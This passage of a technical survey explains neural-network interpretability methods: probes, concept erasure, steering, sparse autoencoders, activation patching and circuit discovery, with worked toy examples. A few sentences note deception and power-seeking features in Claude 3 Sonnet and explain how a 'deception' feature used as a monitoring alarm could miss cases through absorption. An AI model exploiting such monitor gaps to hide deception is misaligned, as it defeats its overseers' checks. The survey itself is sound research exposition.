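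Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and say it is unclear why. Later work has found more. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve, and attention heads transform the curve to estimate how much room is left. The researchers checked this explanation by intervening on the model, and found character sequences that disrupt the count. Goodfire lists many other curved structures, including colours in image models and rhyming words in a language model, and calls the evidence for them "abundant and undeniable".

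In Llama 3.1 8B, distances along these curves correlate closely with differences in the model's outputs. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, Goodfire, 2026) compares distances between activations with differences between output probabilities on questions about days, months, letters and ages. For ages, the correlation was 0.999 for distance along the curve and 0.36 for straight-line distance. For weekdays, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.89.

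But a model may not use a curved representation to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), also from Goodfire, studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway round the circle. This is compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, since changing a month's position on the circle could change which number enters the sum.

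### Information that the network does not use

The main objection to probes is that they can find information the network does not use. If the next layer in the three-neuron example takes input only from the third neuron, a probe can still sort true statements from false ones perfectly, even though whether a statement is true has no effect on the output.

The probe may also have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, in which each word has a fixed, randomly chosen tag. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

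| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe is slightly more accurate on the real task, but it can memorise so well that its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps probes memorise.

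Some researchers dispute how Hewitt and Liang built the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the task resembles a lookup table more than a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), probing a model through prompts scored as the least selective method, although the paper's other tests gave the opposite result. The paper's explanation is that the representation, and not just the probe, may contribute to high accuracy on random tags.

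A good control for a probe depends on what other cues the probe could use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control.

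### Erasing a concept

Control tasks test whether the information is in the activations, but not whether the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses a property by erasing it and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final vectors, removed the directions it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

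| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasing it | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

When BERT could see the word it had to predict, the probe could identify the start of a phrase fairly well, but erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing the starts or ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries only a little at this stage. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may have used them in earlier layers.

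Their method can also remove far more than necessary. In the three-neuron example, removing the first probe's direction still leaves a difference between the group averages. A second round removes that difference too, but leaves only the third neuron's activation. Removing d instead leaves both groups with the same vectors, (0, 2, 1) and (0, 4, 1), so no probe can tell the groups apart. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors to erase one grammatical property.

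In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test for three of the properties, but not for phrase boundaries. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property in two of the three cases. When they removed only difference-of-means directions, erasing the 45 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT seems to use parts of speech, but much less than the original drop to 12.3% suggested.

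*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for erasing a concept with the smallest possible change to the activations. After erasure, no linear probe can get a lower average training loss than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that for a yes-or-no concept, this requires removing at most one direction. But a network's later layers are not linear. If a neuron's activation were 1 for half of the true statements, 5 for the other half, and 3 for all false ones, the averages would be equal and LEACE would remove nothing. Two ReLU neurons in the next layer could still tell true statements from false ones, so an unchanged output after erasure doesn't prove that the network ignores the concept.

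### Steering

*Steering* tests a direction by adding to the activations instead of removing something from them:

```
h_new = h + strength * d
```

If adding the direction to the model's activations makes it behave as though the concept were present, the later layers must respond to that direction. This answers part of the objection to probes, provided that adding a random vector of the same length does not have a similar effect.

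Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, used steering to show that one pattern readable in a model's activations had almost no effect on the time of day it predicted. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift Monday's activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle of weekdays represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts of up to 6.3 degrees in Llama 3.1 8B, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day's activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A vector of the same length along a different direction, taken from early and late times of day, changed it by one to two hours. A random vector of that length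 had almost no effect.

Steering can also push activations to places they never reach in normal use. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes steering as built on the linear representation hypothesis, but the days of the week lie on a circle, and a straight line between two of them cuts across its interior. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre and far from every day. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered in a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours and sometimes went to unrelated words. When they followed the curve instead, probability moved through the days in order.

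Gupta and colleagues found that this smooth progression depends on the layer at which one intervenes. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28, close to the output. At layer 2, equal steps around the circle had little effect near each day and a large effect between days, as if there were seven separate states. Activations from ordinary web text also clustered around the seven days after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the surrounding words. They caution that days of the week are already separate, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently.

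Steering can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use the direction. Suppose the layer after the three-neuron example has a neuron that computes ReLU(h1 - 8), where h1 is the first neuron's activation. The four statements give h1 values between 1 and 5, so this later neuron is inactive for all of them. Adding five times d raises h1 to between 11 and 15, which activates the later neuron and may change the output. Erasing d would leave it inactive.

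## Can activations be split into features without naming them first?

Probes and concept activation vectors can find a concept only if someone has already thought of it and collected examples. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions, called a *dictionary*, from unlabelled activations, and researchers then work out what each direction responds to. The method assumes that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few feature directions from a much larger set, as in superposition. If so, researchers may be able to recover the directions from many such sums.

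### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, whose weights stay fixed. Its *encoder* turns an activation vector h into a long list of numbers, one for each direction in the dictionary. Its *decoder* multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, h':

```
f    = ReLU( W_enc * h + b_enc )
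h'   = f1*d1 + f2*d2 + ... + fn*dn + b_dec

loss = |h - h'|^2  +  λ * (f1 + f2 + ... + fn)
```

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the numbers to zero, and λ sets its weight. Every direction has length 1 here, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the numbers and lengthening the directions. Researchers usually call the learned directions "features", which assumes that they match features of the network.

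Without the penalty, nothing would single out one answer, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can express the same vector in many ways. Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary contains d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is equal to 3\*d1 + 4\*d2, but also to 5\*d3. Both are exact, but the numbers add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the second. This encoder produces it:

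```
f1 = ReLU( x1 - 3/4*x2 )
f2 = ReLU( x2 - 4/3*x1 )
f3 = ReLU( 5/3*x1 + 5/4*x2 - 5 )
```

| Activation | f1 | f2 | f3 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0 | (0, 4) |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) |

The penalty also makes the numbers too small, which is called *shrinkage*. With λ = 0.1, the loss for (3, 4) falls from 0.5 to 0.4975 when f3 drops from 5 to 4.95. A *TopK* SAE avoids this by keeping only the k largest numbers and setting the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so its loss can be the reconstruction error alone, as in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies a TopK SAE to a transformer trained on neural recordings. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature. A related tool, the *transcoder*, predicts a layer's output from its input, and *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*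 (2025) argues for using transcoders instead of SAEs.

Researchers label a learned direction much as they label a neuron, by looking at the inputs that activate it. They can also check which output tokens the direction makes more likely. This check is valuable because the SAE's training doesn't use the network's output. If a direction is active on Arabic text and also makes Arabic characters more likely, the SAE wasn't trained to produce that second effect.

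### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and examined one with 4,096 features most closely.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who studied only neurons would have missed the feature.

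Bricken and colleagues chose that example because it is easy to check. To assess typical features, one member of the team scored a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation. On a scale where anything above 8 was quite interpretable, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Cammarata has since argued that most neurons in larger, modern models are readable, so the gap may be narrower in those models.

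They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and looked for the closest match to each feature. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for matched neurons. The features therefore seem to depend less on the particular training run than the neurons do.

It was unclear whether SAEs would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

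The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones are on references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model started to generate descriptions of itself as the bridge.

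Another feature responds to errors in code. It is active for division by zero and for a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not for the same misspelling in an English sentence. Raising its value made the model report an error in correct code. Making it strongly negative made the model predict the output faulty code would have given without the bug.

Like other kinds of steering, these experiments can push activations far outside their usual range. Removing a feature disturbs the model less, so it gives better evidence of which features the model normally uses. For example, given the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the model predicts "sad". The two features whose removal most weakened this prediction, relative to "happy", were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

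Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, power-seeking and bioweapons. They warn that representing lies is different from lying, and a model trained on a lot of fiction would need to represent deception to predict the text.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Variance is measured in squared lengths, so if they left 35% unexplained, the typical error was 59% as long as an activation's typical distance from the average. The missing part could contain something important, and the model predicts text less well when the SAEs' reconstructions replace its activations.

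Many concepts also have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept has a feature depends mainly on how often it appears in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

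Simply making dictionaries larger is wasteful because many features are "dead", meaning they never become active. Dead features made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, where about 12 million of the 34 million features worked. Templeton and colleagues think that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the model did. But a dictionary can still capture a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City.

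### Splitting

A feature in a small dictionary often becomes several in a larger one. The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven.

Splitting a feature can reveal real distinctions. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while the dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it was active on those that encoded ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

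Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary summarises an ideal set of finer features, which would make the choice of size less important. But the features don't always form a tree, because features in a small dictionary can merge as well as split in a larger one. A count of a model's features therefore means little unless the size of the dictionary is also given.

### Absorption

Splitting a feature into finer ones is a minor problem if together they cover the same cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a general feature can instead remain in the dictionary but fail to activate in some of the cases it seems to cover.

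Their main example comes from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One feature appears to detect words that start with S, but it is inactive for "short". A feature for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction contains a small amount of the "starts with S" direction. Because the "short" feature's activation is about five times as large as the general feature's normally is, it contributes about as much of that direction.

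When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature, the model's preference for S as the first letter fell far more than when they removed any other feature. After they took the "starts with S" part out of that feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information, which the SAE had stored in a feature with a misleading label.

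This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for the word "short", giving "short" the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with those two directions needs two numbers that add up to 2 to reproduce that activation. If the second direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, a single number, 1.41, reproduces it just as well at a lower penalty. The "starts with S" feature then has to be inactive for "short".

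Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in which they knew the true features. An SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't remove it.

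The usual checks on a label can miss absorption because they mostly use inputs on which the feature is active, and "short" is not among them. Templeton and colleagues found it much harder to measure how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present than the reverse. A "deception" feature used as an alarm could therefore miss a kind of deception that has its own feature.

*Matryoshka SAEs*, which Noa Nabeshima described in 2024, are a proposed fix. They order the features and require the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If "starts with S" comes first in the example, it has to reconstruct (1, 1) alone. The squared error is 1 when the feature is active with a value of 1, and 2 when it is inactive, so the loss now penalises turning it off for "short". Later features can still specialise.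 This removes the incentive to turn off general features only to the extent that training puts them early in the order.

### Different features from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical activations, changing only the random numbers that set their initial weights. They paired the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder vectors and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of the features were shared for an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% were shared for one with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

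Each run evidently misses some features that people would find meaningful. For example, one unshared feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a label that scored 0.865 out of 1. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average run's features appeared in none of the others.

Earlier results had been more encouraging. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that their training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that these earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and the older SAE design with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found that design more stable than TopK. They cite a similar pattern in SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, where TopK and JumpReLU features split more often than those of the older design.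 An SAE that avoids shrinkage may therefore do worse in other respects.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Under a looser rule that compares only decoder directions, features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

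The stable features contributed more to the reconstruction. Unstable features are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones, but this still harmed the reconstruction much less. The unstable features also tended to be more superficial, with the word "substring" appearing in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features.

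Two runs can find different directions that still describe the same part of the activation space. The three directions 120 degrees apart in the earlier superposition example can express any vector in their plane using only positive amounts. So can the same three directions turned by 60 degrees. But the closest match between the two sets has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the directions would count as shared under the usual test. Something similar could happen with the circle of weekdays, since a circle has no natural set of separate directions.

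Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features occupy a similar region from run to run, but this region is large, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space.

They also tried a fix that pools the features from several runs, removes near-duplicates and builds a new SAE from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and remained competitive on SAEBench. Other groups have tried training SAEs on text that the model itself generated, or tying each direction to typical examples in the data.

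### Features from random transformers

SAEs can also find interpretable features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled a sample of features, then used each label to judge whether the feature was active on the marked tokens in a text. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones.

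When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, the scores fell close to chance, so the method can fail when there is no structure to find. One possible explanation for the random transformers' scores is that the text itself has sparse structure, because any given word is rare, and random weights preserve much of it. In that case, the SAE correctly describes the text, but a researcher could mistake that description for something the model has learned.

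Bricken and colleagues had run a similar test in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many features for single tokens but could make little sense of the rest, and concluded that training had created richer structure. Heap and colleagues similarly found that features in the later layers of trained models were active on a wider range of tokens, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. The label scores don't measure this difference, so a random model can score well, just as a randomised image network can produce a convincing saliency map.

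A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects learned computation. A feature's effect on the model's output is better evidence, because a transformer with random weights makes no sensible predictions that a feature could improve.

### How people use SAEs in 2026

Anthropic still uses SAEs to study its models' behaviour. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described a typical procedure. Researchers find a conversation in which a model behaves in a worrying way and look for important active features, such as one for distress or for noticing that the conversation is a test. They can then monitor other conversations for the same features, or trace how those features affect the answer.

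Even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations to sort through, and many concern grammar or particular words. A project in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore averaged the residual stream over each speaker's whole turn and trained an SAE on the averages. The researchers tried this SAE and an ordinary one on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a conversation in which an assistant wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's most active feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

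Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones. Both tests measure how well the labels describe a conversation, not whether the network uses the features. The average over a whole turn is also a vector that may not occur at any position in the network. These limits may not matter for finding conversations that deserve a closer look.

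### Parts of the network or products of the tool?

Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really made of features, though they thought finding similar features in two transformers suggested that features were more than a convenient description. After their experiments with seeds, Paulo and Belrose called an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

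The answer probably differs from feature to feature. A direction is unlikely to be just a product of the tool if it reappears in nearly every run and removing it changes the output as expected from its label. The boundaries between features are less certain, because they vary with the tool's settings. Whether San Francisco is one feature or eleven depends on the size of the dictionary, and whether the feature for words starting with S covers "short" depends partly on the sparsity penalty.

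Researchers can sometimes test whether a pattern comes from the model or from flaws in the dictionary. Anthropic's team had noticed that the same text in English and French activates more of the same features as the text gets longer. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuits Updates* (2025) considers whether such flaws could cause this. If they did, the features for the English and French versions of a paragraph should overlap about as much in the first sentence as in the last. They overlapped more in the last sentence, while the features for unrelated texts overlapped less there, which suggests that the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text.

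We cannot tell from the activations alone whether (3, 4) in the first example is one feature or two, because both descriptions are exact. We may be able to tell from the next layer. If that layer has a neuron that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 - 6), the neuron is active for (3, 4) but not for (3, 0) or (0, 4), so the network treats the combination as something distinct. If the next layer only uses x1 and x2 separately, the third direction is in the dictionary because it lowered the penalty.

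## Which parts of a network produce a given output?

Even a good list of features doesn't show which of them produced a particular output. Ablation measures what a component contributed, but researchers often want to know why a network treats two inputs differently. They can investigate this with *activation patching*, in which they run the network on one input but replace an activation with its value from a run on the other.

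The toy network outputs 6 for the input (3, 1) and 8 for (1, 3):

| Run | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Input (1, 3) | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Input (1, 3), with h2 from (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Input (1, 3), with h1 from (3, 1) | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Patching h2 restores the output of 6, while patching h1 changes nothing. So h2 accounts for the whole difference in output between the two inputs, although h1 contributes 8 to both outputs and h2 never contributes more than -2. This result depends on which two inputs are compared. For (0, 0), where both neurons and the output are zero, patching in only h1 from (3, 1) raises the output to 8, and patching in only h2 lowers it to -2.

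With a language model, researchers choose two prompts that differ only in the detail they want to study, such as a name. Anything the prompts share, including most of the grammar, then cancels out in the comparison.

### Estimating the effects with a gradient

Activation patching needs a forward pass for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together:

```
effect of patching a  ≈  (a_other - a) * dy/da
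```

Here a is the component's activation and dy/da is the gradient, both in the run that the researcher wants to alter, and a_other is the component's activation in the other run. For h2 in the run on (1, 3), the estimate is (2 - 0) * (-1) = -2, which is exact because y is a weighted sum of the two neurons.

Activation patching takes on the order of n times k forward passes for n pairs of inputs and k components, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each head on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take about 144,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, so the same 1,000 pairs would take 2,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes.

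The estimate can be wrong where the function is nonlinear. Suppose the toy network's output feeds another neuron, z = ReLU(y - 7). For (1, 3), patching h2 lowers z from 1 to 0, a fall of 1, but the formula predicts a fall of 2. For (3, 1), z is 0 and its gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no effect, although patching h2 raises z to 1.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimates with the real effects in a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions. The estimates accounted for only about 27% of the variation in the real effects and tended to be about twice as large. A later variant, which *Unboxing the Black Box* credits to Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over points between the two runs, an idea taken from integrated gradients. In the example with z, the gradient is -1 as h2 goes from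 0 to 1 and 0 as h2 goes from 1 to 2. The average is -0.5, and multiplying it by the change in h2, which is 2, gives the correct change of -1.

### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model fills in a missing name. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification and looked for the attention heads responsible. They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. It averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

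The comparison run used the same sentences with three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice and there is no correct answer. The paper also introduced *path patching*, a narrower form of patching that changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen destination, without passing through other heads. The measured effect of a head therefore excludes what other heads do with its output.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards:

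1. They looked for heads that affect the logits directly. Patching three heads near the end of the network lowered the logit difference a lot. These *name movers* attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two *negative name movers* do the opposite and lower the logit of the name they attend to.
2. They looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", and found four earlier heads that change the name movers' query vectors. When they patched these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They named them *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.
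3. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so they looked for heads that signal there that the name is a repeat. *Duplicate token heads* attend from the second "John" to the first. *Induction heads* attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first one. They can do so because *previous token heads* have already copied information about "John" to that word.
4. As a check, they removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these *backup name movers* to the circuit.

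The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Its main classes find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the remaining one, which is a method a person could also use.

Wang and colleagues tested the individual steps as well as the whole. For example, they calculated what a name mover would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

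To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with its average over the sentences with three names. The logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. But a simpler circuit, without the backup or negative name movers, came closer to the full model's logit difference, with a gap of 0.1 rather than 0.46. A circuit can therefore closely match the model's output while leaving out heads that the model can use for the task.

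Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of *completeness*, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares what remains. The circuit and the model stayed similar when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class. But when they searched for the sets that made the two differ most, the gap reached 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference. They could not interpret most of these sets, which mixed heads from several classes. They had also left the MLP layers out of the analysis, although the model can't do the task if every MLP layer after the first is removed.

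The circuit did help predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead had almost no effect. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

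### Automated search

Finding such a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. *ACDC* (automated circuit discovery) automates the step of deciding which connections matter. It treats attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes of a graph and draws an edge wherever one node's output can reach another. It then patches the edges one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output.

Each of these measurements requires another forward pass. Syed and colleagues instead scored all the edges with the gradient formula and kept the highest-scoring ones, a method they call *edge attribution patching*. They compared the results with circuits that people had found by hand for three tasks. Their method recovered the circuits better than ACDC for two tasks and worse for the third.

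This is surprising, since the gradient only approximates the effects that ACDC measures directly. A rough estimate may be enough to separate important edges from unimportant ones. The comparison may also favour the wrong method, because circuits found by hand are imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend using the gradient to discard most edges and ACDC to examine the rest. This combination did better than the gradient alone on the task where they tried it.

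The gradient scores vary a lot from input to input, according to work that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites. Averaging over many prompts helps, but the resulting circuit may not describe any single prompt very well.

### How the ablation changes the score

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers remove everything outside it. Suppose someone claims that h2 alone explains why the toy network gives different outputs for (3, 1) and (1, 3), and tests this by removing h1. If they replace h1 with its average over the two inputs, which is 4, the outputs remain 6 and 8, and the circuit gets a perfect score. If they set h1 to zero, the outputs become -2 and 0. The circuit then fails if the score compares each output with the original, but passes if the score uses the difference between the two outputs, which is still 2.

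Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices of this kind:

- how finely to divide the model into components
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or entire paths
- what value to put in place of an activation
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the original signal or restore it in a run on another input
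- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers on circuits and found that no two used exactly the same method. Wang and colleagues, for instance, described their circuit in terms of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues studied this circuit and two others, they found that small and apparently reasonable changes to the method often led to significantly different scores.

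They conclude that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same template, so the heads outside the circuit still supplied information about grammar, and the circuit only had to supply the right name. Setting those heads to zero would have required the circuit to supply much more. The 87% therefore applies to one version of the task, and it can be compared directly with another paper's score only if both used the same kind of ablation.

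### Comparing the methods

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) tried to make such comparisons fairer with *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods on the same four tasks and five models. The best methods for finding circuits used attribution or *mask optimisation*, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep.

The benchmark also tests methods for finding where a model represents an intermediate quantity it needs for a task. *Distributed alignment search* performed best. It learns directions such that patching them from one input into another changes the output as expected if the quantity had changed. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, by which Mueller and colleagues mean the original coordinates of the activation vector.

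Distributed alignment search had an advantage over sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because it is trained to find the quantity in question. That doesn't explain why SAE features did no better than the original coordinates, which were not trained to represent any specific quantity. But the result covers only a few tasks where researchers already knew what to look for, and much of the case for SAEs is that they can find features nobody had thought of.

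Other researchers then entered their own methods in a competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did discarding components whose effects were unstable. The competition scored each method over a range of circuit sizes, so entrants could not win just by choosing a convenient size.

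### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLP layers are large components that can do many unrelated jobs. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to build circuits from learned features rather than from whole heads and layers. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later layer.

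Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, a replacement with 10 million features predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts that the original predicted wrongly or very confidently, so the rest were harder to match than ordinary text.

To study a particular prompt, researchers bring the replacement model closer to the original. They fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. They also add *error nodes*, which supply the part of each MLP layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error nodes make up the difference, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same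 way.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the total input to a feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes:

```
contribution of s to t  =  activation of s  *  weight from s to t
```

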